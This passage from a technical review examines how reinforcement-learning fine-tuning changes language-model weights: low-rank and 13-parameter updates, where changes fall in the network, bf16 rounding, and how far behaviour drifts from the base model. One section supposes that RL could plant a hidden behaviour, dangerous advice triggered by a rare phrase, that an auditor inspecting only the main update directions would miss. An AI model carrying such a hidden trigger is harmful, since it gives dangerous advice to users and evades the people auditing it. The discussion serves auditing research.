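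The company had expected this from a calculation of how much information a reward carries. In SFT, every token of an example tells the model something. In a policy gradient method with one right-or-wrong reward per answer, the reward supplies at most about one bit per answer, however long the answer is. Their MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each:

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1 \text{ bit} = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

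Rank-one LoRA has about 3 million adjustable numbers for the 8-billion-weight Llama model that Thinking Machines trained. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per number, which would give this LoRA a capacity of about 6 million bits, ample room for all the information the rewards could provide. The same calculation puts the information from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards at 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce that model's results.

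The argument limits only what a model can learn about the reward. Training can change other things too, because each update also depends on the text the model happened to sample, and full training can store the effects of that text across billions of weights. A few bits can also change behaviour a lot, since one bit is enough to choose between two complicated behaviours that a model already has. The company notes that the estimate is an upper bound and may not hold for other kinds of RL, such as methods that also learn to predict their environment.

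### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further below full training. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest directions of each original matrix and lets training adjust only how they combine:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_i v_i P_i\Bigr)V^{\top}$$

U, Σ and V describe those two directions, and each Pᵢ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers vᵢ, which many weight matrices can share. Thirteen such numbers take 26 bytes in bf16.

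Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT with the same parameter counts reached only 83% and 84%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 88.2% before training, under a different test setup, and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. By these figures the gain is under four points instead of fifteen, so the fifteen-point gain may partly reflect the format of the answers.

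Harder problems leave more room for improvement. The next table averages GSM8K and five more difficult benchmarks.

| Model | Numbers trained | Before RL | After RL | Full training | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
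| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 392 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

Fewer than 400 trained numbers were enough for most of the gain in each model, and 13 to 16 gave 29% to 66% of it in the two Instruct models. Llama models responded less, and barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already have the knowledge they need and that RL mainly changes their style, for example by making answers longer. They add that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and that their results cover only mathematics.

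Training a few parameters can change many weights. Each of the 13 numbers feeds into many matrices and can alter every entry in them, so a 26-byte update can be completely dense. The update's directions also come from the original weights and a random choice made before training, so the gain evidently does not depend on finding one special direction. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues trained a rank-one LoRA, its update had almost no overall similarity to the strongest direction of a full RL update.

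### Enough for the score, or everything that was learned

Part of an update is *sufficient* for a benchmark if adding only that part to the base model gives the same score as adding the whole update. It is *complete* if the two resulting models behave alike on every prompt an auditor cares about. Cai and colleagues' results support sufficiency for mathematics, but Ye and colleagues' results are evidence against completeness, because models with nearly the same reasoning scores can differ in safety and instruction following.

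Suppose that RL also taught a model to give dangerous advice whenever a prompt contained a rare phrase. No mathematics benchmark contains the phrase, so the rank-one model would keep 99% of the gain whether or not the strongest directions carried the hidden behaviour. An auditor who studied only those directions would leave out about 96% of the DAPO update's energy, and might explain the better scores correctly but miss the dangerous behaviour.

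A useful reverse experiment would subtract the strongest directions from the RL model and test what remains. If the gain survived, those directions would be sufficient but not necessary, which is plausible because other directions also produce gains on their own. If an unwanted behaviour survived, the auditor would know to look for it elsewhere in the update.

When a developer confines RL to a rank-one LoRA or to 13 numbers, the auditor doesn't face this problem, because the small update is the only change to the model. But the 13 numbers (26 bytes) act only through billions of frozen weights, and an auditor could not learn from reading them what the model now does differently.

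## Where in the network the changes fall

An auditor who cannot read every changed weight would at least like to know where to look. According to the third step of the hopeful argument, RL makes its changes in predictable places. Researchers call such updates "localized", but they use the word in three senses:

| Localized in | Meaning | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A few layers | Most of the change sits in a small part of the network | Skip the other layers |
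| The same positions | Separate RL runs from one base model change the same weights | Predict where a new run will make changes |
| A part with a known function | The change sits in a component whose job researchers have identified | Infer what kind of behaviour changed |

An auditor might be able to predict which weights RL changes, narrow the changes to a few layers, or know what the changes do, but none of these implies another. For example, if every RL run changed the same scattered tenth of the weights in every matrix, an auditor could predict the positions exactly but could not skip any layer, and would not know what the changes did.

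### Layers

Mukherjee and colleagues counted the changed weights in each layer and matrix of a DPO model and a PRIME model. The share of changed weights was nearly the same everywhere except in layer normalization, a small set of weights that rescale the signals between the large matrices. These weights hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues also found that RL spreads its changes over the whole stack of layers. They write that most RL updates occur in the "intermediate layers", but they are contrasting these layers with the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output head (the matrix that turns the last vector into scores for the next token) and the normalization weights. Between the embedding and the head, the amount of change stays fairly steady with depth. SFT did much the same in their models, except that it also changed the output head substantially.

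Rounding may explain why normalization weights stay the same. They usually start training at 1, and neighbouring bf16 values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight there needs about 7,800 full-size steps in one direction to cross half that gap and change its stored value. The weights may therefore look unchanged because they are large, whether or not RL was pushing them.

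### Positions

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs from the same base model by measuring what share of the weights that one run changed also changed in the other. If the positions of the changes were independent across runs, this share would equal the share of all weights that the other run changed.

| What differed between runs A and B | Weights changed by A and B | A's changes also in B (chance) | B's changes also in A (chance) |
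|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The overlap is 1.6 to 2.6 times what chance would give, so the positions are partly predictable. But even when two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, about 40% of the weights changed in each run were not changed in the other. In the last row, A is a DPO run and B is a PRIME run, so an auditor who used the DPO run to predict which weights PRIME changed would have found only a third of them.

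Zhu and colleagues compared five public RL models that share the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 base but differ in data and algorithm. For each pair of runs, they computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one changed. In the seven weight matrices of the model's 13th layer, the average index was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. If the runs had changed equally many weights, each would have shared about 73% of its changes with another run, compared with 60% by chance. Chance agreement is high because these runs changed more than half of the weights in that layer.

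When Zhu and colleagues mapped how many of the five runs had changed each weight, the shared changes formed stripes. The stripes run along rows in the matrices that compute an attention layer's queries, keys and values, and down columns in the matrix that combines the layer's results. Both correspond to internal coordinates of the attention heads, the units that an attention layer runs in parallel. In the team's own training run, the stripes were visible by step 240 and kept their shape through step 1,200 while the number of changed weights grew. Llama and Mistral models have similar stripes.

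### Same positions, unrelated changes

Overlap ignores whether each weight went up or down, so two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. Suppose that two runs each change the first four of eight weights:

$$A = (1, -1, 1, -1, 0, 0, 0, 0), \qquad B = (1, 1, -1, -1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

Their positions match perfectly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, is

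$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert} = \frac{1 - 1 - 1 + 1}{2 \times 2} = 0$$

Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two RL models with 1.5 billion weights each and found that they were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine near zero, in almost every layer. They found the same for two RL models with 7 billion weights each.

In the 7-billion-weight pair, training changed 14.3% of the weights in one model and 23.3% in the other. 11.5% of the weights changed in both, more than three times the roughly 3.3% expected by chance. About half of these shared changes (5.6% of all weights) were in opposite directions, as expected if the signs were random. But for DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, only about a tenth of the shared changes were in opposite directions.

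Wu and colleagues take the orthogonality to mean that each RL run finds its own "shortcut" through the space of possible weights. Averaging the 7-billion-weight pair supports this interpretation, because the resulting model solved 63.0% of MATH problems, fewer than either original model (72.5% and 80.1%) or their common base (71.5%). But two updates can share a component and still have a cosine near zero. If 4% of each update's energy went into the same direction and the rest was unrelated noise, the cosine would be only 0.04. In the DAPO update of Cai and colleagues, the strongest direction held about that share of the energy and was enough to reproduce most of the gain.

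The signs of the weight changes affect a model's output much more than their positions do. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how much a small step along an update changes a model's next-token probabilities, as a KL divergence, then repeated the measurement with the same positions and sizes but random signs. In released RLVR models of 7 to 8 billion weights, the real updates changed the output 264 to 1,226 times as much as the randomized ones. An auditor who knew which weights had changed and by how much, but not in which direction, would therefore know very little about the update's effect.

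### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the changed weights are enough on their own. After a full training run they recorded which weights had changed, returned to the starting model and trained again on the same data with the same settings. This time they set the gradient of every other weight to zero at each step:

$$g_{\text{used}} = m \odot g$$

The mask m is 1 for each weight that the full run changed and 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The restricted models did slightly better than the full ones. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9 over five tests, compared with 40.3 for the full model. With PRIME, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2% for the restricted model and 69.8% for the full one.

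The restricted runs also ended close to the full ones. With a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and with a tolerance of 0.0001 all of them did. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training produce nearly identical models. But the frozen weights match automatically, so these percentages should be compared with how closely the *starting* models matched the full runs. If the full runs were about as sparse as the released models trained with the same methods, the starting models already matched them at roughly 81% of the weights for DPO and 77% for PRIME. On that assumption, about a third of the weights that DPO was free to change, and two fifths of those that PRIME was free to change, ended at different values in the two runs. Matching at the looser tolerance is weak evidence, because released RL stages typically move the weights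 by about a thousandth of their size or less. For a weight of 0.015, that is about 0.000015, well below the tolerance of 0.0001.

The mask comes from a completed run, so this experiment does not help predict which weights RL will change. Mukherjee and colleagues also did not retrain a random set of weights of the same size, so their result does not show that these particular weights were special.

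### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues theorize that separate runs change the same positions because each RL step passes through three "gates". One limits the size of the step, one steers it, and one hides part of it.

The size limit starts from the policy π, the model's distribution over answers. RL with a KL penalty of strength β has an ideal target, the reference distribution q reweighted by the reward R:

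$$\tilde q(y|x) \propto q(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Zhu and colleagues treat a training step as fitting the model to this target. They prove that, for a small enough step, the new policy lies no further from the old one than the target does, up to a vanishing error:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) \le (1+o(1))\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

For the many RLVR recipes that have no KL penalty, the theory relies on PPO's clipping rule. The proof assumes that clipping keeps every token's probability within a set margin of its old value. In practice, clipping only removes the incentive to move a probability beyond that margin, and updates for other tokens can still push it past.

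A limit on the change in policy gives a limit on the change in weights. For a small change Δ, the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the model's answers are to each combination of weights. This sensitivity is what the theory calls curvature. If the divergence is at most K, and the curvature in every direction the update could take is at least μ, then

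$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

up to a small error. The bound is only as good as μ. If some combination of weights hardly affects the answers, μ is close to zero and the update can be very large without violating the limit. Zhu and colleagues do not measure μ, and the bound covers one step out of hundreds or thousands.

The steering gate concerns the principal directions of the base model's matrices. A standard theorem limits how far the strongest k directions of a matrix can turn when training adds an update ΔW:

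$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

Here Θ is the largest angle between the old and new sets of directions, ‖ΔW‖₂ is the update's largest singular value, and the denominator is the difference between the kth singular value and the next one. Zhu and colleagues use this result and the earlier limit on how far singular values can move to argue that RL preserves the base model's structure and that its steps drift away from the principal directions into directions of low curvature.

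The last part of that argument is unproven. The paper's subtitle says that RLVR "provably learns off the principals", but the proofs cover only the size of the change. They show that a small update of any kind cannot turn the principal directions far, not that training avoids those directions.

The last gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes and so makes the regions that RL favours stand out.

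Shiromani's measurements are hard to reconcile with the claim that RL moves weights in directions of low curvature. The study defines an update's leverage as the curvature along it divided by the average for random updates of the same size. Leverage was 388 to 1,508 for RLVR stages and only about 5 for SFT, so RL moved the weights in directions of unusually high curvature. A weaker form of the theory could still hold. Moving a large network's weights in most directions has almost no effect, so a direction can have hundreds of times the average curvature and still be far below the maximum. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because leverage fell as SFT runs moved further from their starting point, and the SFT stages had moved about a hundred times further than the RL stages.

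A second measurement in the same study compares individual weights within each matrix. The score is above 1 if the larger changes fall on the more sensitive weights and below 1 if they fall on the less sensitive ones. RLVR stages scored between 1.1 and 2.0. Storage in bf16 can inflate the score, but these results give no evidence that RL avoids sensitive weights.

### Testing the steering

Curvature takes too much compute to calculate for models that write long answers, so Zhu and colleagues tested the theory indirectly, beginning with the principal directions. They compared SFT and RL models with their starting points, including the matched pair trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. RL rotated the principal directions much less than SFT did and left the singular values almost unchanged.

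Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated these measurements in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, using their own training runs with an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model. They first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either RLVR or on-policy distillation from a larger teacher.

| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged bf16 weights | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
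| Rotation of principal directions in one layer | over 10° | about 1° | under 0.5° |
| Relative shift in singular values | about 0.001 | about 0.0001 | about 0.00001 |

The contrast is large and consistent, but it may reflect only the size of the updates. SFT ran for over 5,000 steps and started at ten times the learning rate of the other two. A rough calculation shows how much a random update would change the singular values. When an update ΔW is small, each singular value changes by about uᵀΔWv, where u and v are its singular vectors. For a random update to an n-by-n matrix, these n components together make up about 1/n of the update's squared norm, so the combined change in the singular values is about 1/√n of the update's norm. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and an update of one thousandth of the weights' norm, that change is 0.001/64, or about 0.000016, of the weights' norm. If the RLVR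 update was of that size, as it is in comparable released models, a random update would have preserved the singular values about as well.

Zhu and colleagues also tested individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its top k directions and defined the principal weights as the entries with the largest magnitudes in the rebuilt matrix. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and changed small weights more often. Some principal weights were small in the original matrix, and when they excluded these, RL changed the remaining ones even less often relative to chance.

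In another experiment, part of a 1.5-billion-weight model was frozen and the rest was trained with RL. Unlike the mask of Mukherjee and colleagues, the masks that determined which weights to train depend only on the base model, so anyone can compute them before training. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
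|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest scores and moved the model's answers away from the base model most slowly. This agrees with the theory, but the differences are small. After 500 steps, the mask the theory recommends beat a random one of the same size by 1.5 points, and nearly all of that difference came from one benchmark, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The paper gives no margins of error for the scores. Rounding could also cause the slow movement, since principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need more steps before their bf16 values change.

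PiSSA, a version of LoRA whose two thin matrices start from the principal directions of W, provides another test of the theory because training acts on those directions from the outset. Zhu and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA at several ranks and learning rates. They found no clear advantage for PiSSA, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates. They attribute the collapse to forcing RL into directions it would otherwise avoid. A simpler explanation is that one of LoRA's matrices starts at zero and neither of PiSSA's does, so the same learning rate can change W by very different amounts. The 13-parameter experiments of Morris and colleagues also count against a strict version of the theory, because RL achieved much of its usual gain through only the two strongest directions of each matrix.

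### Does weight size explain the overlap?

Weight size could be a simpler reason that separate runs change the same positions. Small weights pass Miahi and Belilovsky's rounding threshold first, and runs from the same base model start with the same small weights. Weight size also predicts well how many weights change in a single step. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives a formula that compares each step with the size of the weight. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, the formula predicted that 0.3% to 0.7% of the weights would change, and 0.4% to 0.5% did.

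Shen and colleagues' figures show how strong the effect of size is over a whole run. They report what share of each method's changes fell on the smallest 30% of weights: 31.9% for SFT, 53.6% for on-policy distillation and 73.5% for RLVR. (An appendix gives 50% as the default cut-off, but SFT changed so many weights that its figure is arithmetically possible only with a cut-off near 30%.) Together with the total share of changed weights, this gives the chance that a small or a larger weight changed:

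| Method | All weights changed | Smallest 30% changed | Other 70% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| On-policy distillation | 46% | 83% | 31% |
| RLVR | 28% | 68% | 11% |

Under RLVR, a small weight was more than six times as likely to change as a larger one. Now imagine two such runs that have nothing in common except these two probabilities. The share of weights that both would change is

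$$0.3 \times 0.68^2 + 0.7 \times 0.105^2 \approx 0.146$$

Each run changed 27.8% of the weights, so if a weight's size made no difference to whether it changed, about 28% of one run's changes would also appear in the other. Taking size into account raises the expected overlap to about 53%. This excess over chance is larger than Mukherjee and colleagues found between random seeds. Dividing the weights more finely by size would probably predict still more overlap.

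This calculation shows that overlap as large as researchers have reported can arise without any shared function. It is an inference that combines different models and different tests for change, and it does not prove that size causes all the overlap. Small weights might also receive more consistent pushes, in which case rounding would only exaggerate a real tendency for training to change them. Shiromani found a related artifact in models trained without fp32 master weights. Their larger changes fell on the more sensitive weights, but this pattern was absent when the same training kept an fp32 copy.

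The most elaborate control in Zhu and colleagues does not settle the matter. They took two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and rewrote their weights without changing what the layers compute. In an attention layer, the value matrix W_V produces vectors that the output matrix W_O later reads. Multiplying both by the same rotation R,

$$W_V' = W_V R, \qquad W_O' = W_O R,$$

turns the vectors one way and then undoes the turn, so the output stays exactly the same. In one of the two layers they also shuffled the order of the attention heads. After RL, the changed positions in the rewritten layers overlapped with those of an ordinary run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap in all the other layers stayed high. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the geometry of the base model determines where RL makes changes.

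The experiment rules out the explanation that a layer's function alone determines which positions change, because the function was the same before and after the rotation. But a rotation mixes each weight with others, so a position that held a small weight may now hold a large one. The overlap would therefore also vanish if weight size caused it. The rotation also preserves the singular values of both matrices and expresses the same directions in new coordinates. A theory about principal directions would predict the same update in those coordinates, so the loss of overlap is no evidence for that theory over the simpler explanation of weight size.

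To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare weights of equal size. If different runs still changed the same ones, or if principal weights still changed less often than others of the same size, size could not be the reason. Researchers could also save the fp32 master weights and check whether the same ones moved furthest in each run, which would remove the effect of rounding. None of the overlap studies reports either test. The stripes need the same check, since a row of unusually small weights would also appear as a stripe.

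### A channel instead of a set of positions

On-policy distillation falls between SFT and RLVR on all of these measures. It started from the same model as RLVR and used the same learning rate but changed about twice as many weights, so the learning rate cannot explain that difference. The two also differed in batch size, number of steps and training signal.

Shen and colleagues also found a kind of localization in directions. The stable rank of the distillation update stayed low and steady throughout training, while that of SFT grew and that of RLVR shrank. From the first checkpoint they measured, the 16 strongest input directions of the distillation update were already close to the final ones. The team calls this subspace locking. They then took the 16 directions found about a fifth of the way through training and confined all later updates to them:

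$$g_{\text{used}} = g\,V_{16}V_{16}^{\top}$$

The columns of V₁₆ are the 16 directions. Under this restriction, distillation continued essentially as well as before, while SFT got worse. The stable rank changed in nearly the same way when the teacher wrote the answers, so the locking did not depend on on-policy data. The locking also persisted when the teacher guided only a quarter of the tokens. The stable rank followed a different course only when the researchers replaced most of the teacher's signal with a reward for correct answers.

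A few directions that appear early and persist would be more useful to an auditor than a scattered set of positions. But Shen and colleagues did not confine RLVR to such directions, and RLVR approached its final directions more gradually. They also did not try 16 random directions, and since rank-one LoRA can match full RL training, many small sets of directions might have worked equally well. All their runs used Qwen3 models on reasoning tasks.

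### Location and function

To show that RL changed a part of the network with a known function, researchers need to test independently what that part does and intervene on the change RL made there. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a method that does both for models that read images. The researchers first disturbed a pre-RL model in small, targeted ways to learn which layers matter for which task. Early and middle layers mattered most for vision, and late layers for reasoning. They then looked for consistent RL changes in each region and tested them by merging layers from different models. This map is still coarse, because "late layers" covers a large part of the network and "reasoning" covers many different abilities.

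The studies of overlap, stripes and principal weights contain no such test. They show that separate RL runs change the same weights more often than chance predicts, which supports localization only in the sense of position, and only as a tendency. An auditor may be able to predict much of this overlap by sorting the base model's weights by size, without examining the RL model. The changes are not confined to a few layers, and an auditor cannot tell from their positions alone what RL taught the model.

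## How close behaviour stays to the base model

The fourth step of the hopeful argument is that, after RL, a model should still answer much as its base model did. Comparing weights can't show whether this is true. Zhu and colleagues showed, by rotating layers, that two models can have very different weights and behave identically. Shiromani showed, by randomizing signs, that two updates of the same size can differ enormously in effect.

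To measure behaviour, researchers have to run both models. They can retest abilities that the training did not target, where a large loss is called catastrophic forgetting. They can also compare the probabilities the two models give to the same text.

### Less forgetting at the same accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues used both SFT and RL to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and to train OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator. Both methods used the same prompts. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. RL used only a success-or-failure reward and had no KL penalty. The team then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing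 drawers.

The team trained dozens of models with each method under different settings, because milder training usually makes a model both learn less and forget less, so comparing one run per method would prove little. They then compared the highest old-task score each method reached at each level of accuracy on the new task. As RL improved on the new task, its old-task scores hardly moved. SFT's old-task scores fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop on the old ones. For the language models, the published settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL, an imbalance that should favour SFT. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same SFT trade-off in chemistry.

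The team then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\,\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\bigr]$$

where π₀ is the base model and π the trained one. The prompts come from the new task, so a developer can calculate this without deciding which old abilities matter. In the language models, a quadratic curve in this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues call the relationship an empirical forgetting law.

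### The digit task and its ideal labels

The law held more tightly, with an R² of 0.96, in ParityMNIST, the toy digit-labelling task described earlier in which only parity counts. The task is small enough that a model can be trained to completion hundreds of times. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. They collected about 500 trained versions per method, including checkpoints from the middle of runs.

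They tried two arbitrary sets of SFT labels. One labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the other randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. The two sets gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results from both sets and from RL fell on the same curve.

If KL divergence determines forgetting, then SFT on labels that keep it low should cause very little forgetting. The team could work out those labels exactly by taking the base network's probabilities, dropping the wrong labels and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. The table applies this to the earlier invented example, in which the picture shows a 4.

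| Label | Base network | Ideal labels | SFT with the label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 9 (wrong) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence, target first | 0 | 0.22 | 4.61 |

Both targets are perfectly accurate, but the second is about twenty times as far from the base network. (The paper defines the ideal labels with the base model first. Taken literally, that divergence is infinite for any perfect labelling, because the base network gives wrong labels some probability. If the wrong labels are left out, either order gives the same answer.)

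SFT on the ideal labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. In this task, forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the network learned rather than on whether it was trained with SFT or RL.

### Why RL stays close

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes bad ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out which of these differences matters.

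| Source of answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also pushes down incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The results differ between rows but hardly between columns. The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy with much smaller KL divergence than the other methods, so the source of the answers seems to be what matters.

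A theorem offers a reason. Suppose that each answer is simply right or wrong. Sampling from the current model π_t and discarding the wrong answers gives a new distribution q_t, which is the closest one to π_t among all those that are always right. Training then fits the model to q_t, and the process repeats:

$$q_t = \arg\min_{q \in P^*} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi)$$

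P* is the set of distributions that are always right, and Π is the set of distributions the model can represent. Under the theorem's assumptions, this process converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

which is the perfect solution closest to the starting model. Zhu and colleagues' bound limits a single step, whereas this result concerns where training ends.

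The theorem relies on strong assumptions. There must be finitely many answers, and Π must be an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class that neural networks do not generally form, as the paper acknowledges. The model must be able to represent a perfect solution and must also give every answer some probability. Strictly speaking, these two conditions contradict each other if any answer is wrong, so the theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit. Each fit to q_t must also be exact, or the errors across all fits must add up to a finite total.

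Ordinary policy gradient takes one small step per round instead of doing a full fit. In the digit example, the closest perfect solution keeps the original ratio between the right labels, 4 and 8, at 0.60 to 0.19. But the average RL step raises the score for 4 by 0.120 and the score for 8 by only 0.038, which strengthens the model's preference for 4. RL thus tends to sharpen the model's preferences among right answers and misses the closest solution, which could be one reason why the ideal labels beat RL.

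The theorem also minimises the divergence with the trained model as the first argument, while the forgetting law puts the base model first. The order made little difference in the toy task, where the divergence with the trained model first still predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93.

### Weight changes as predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the distinction between weights and behaviour directly in the same toy task by trying to predict forgetting from other quantities.

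| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (largest difference in the probability of any set of answers) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
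| Sparsity or rank of the update | not applicable |

The distance a network's weights moved did not reliably predict forgetting, since some networks forgot after much smaller movements than others made without forgetting. Weighting each change by how sensitive the network's old-task outputs were to that weight improved the prediction only moderately.

Sparsity and rank have no correlation score because the sparsity vanished in fp32 and every method produced full-rank updates. Neither property therefore explains why RL forgets less, though the team did not test an approximate measure of rank.

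Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, report a similar failure in a language model with 7 billion weights. They tracked three norms of the weight change during fine-tuning as possible early warnings of catastrophic forgetting. None of the norms noticeably separated runs with severe forgetting from the others. For an auditor, the size of the weight change alone is therefore a poor guide to which abilities survived.

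### Replications

Other laboratories have found the same basic result. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks, using answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model for SFT. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
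|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

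The other tasks include two safety tests, one on resisting jailbreaks and one on refusing harmful requests. Chen and colleagues also attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Plain REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate, learned less than GRPO but forgot about as little.

They also found that the answers have to be refreshed during training, which the four-way comparison could not show. SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting, but there was little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. *GFT* (2026) reports the same ranking on a small mathematics model, where SFT moved furthest from the base model and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close and largely preserved the model's earlier abilities.

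Chen and colleagues found weaker support for the forgetting law. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. Some pairs of runs contradict the law. GRPO on arithmetic puzzles moved the smallest Llama model by 70.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) without hurting its performance on other tasks. A small Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after SFT on its own earlier answers to general-knowledge questions, though it moved by only 3.0 nats. Divergences from different tasks may not be comparable, since they add up over the tokens of an answer and some tasks need longer answers. Within a single task, GRPO always had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, but the order of the two SFT methods varied.

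### Exceptions

Models trained with RL can forget too, especially when they learn several tasks in a row. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that read images on five recent tasks, from medical questions to navigation. With GRPO, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 59.3% when tested on each task right after training on it, but 48.5% on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. With GSPO, a related method, the average fell from 70.1% to 55.9%, and with SFT it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

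Luo and colleagues argue that the forgetting law uses the wrong prompts. Closeness on the new task protects old abilities only if the old and new prompts are similar. They prove a bound that uses prompts from the old task instead:

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \le B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

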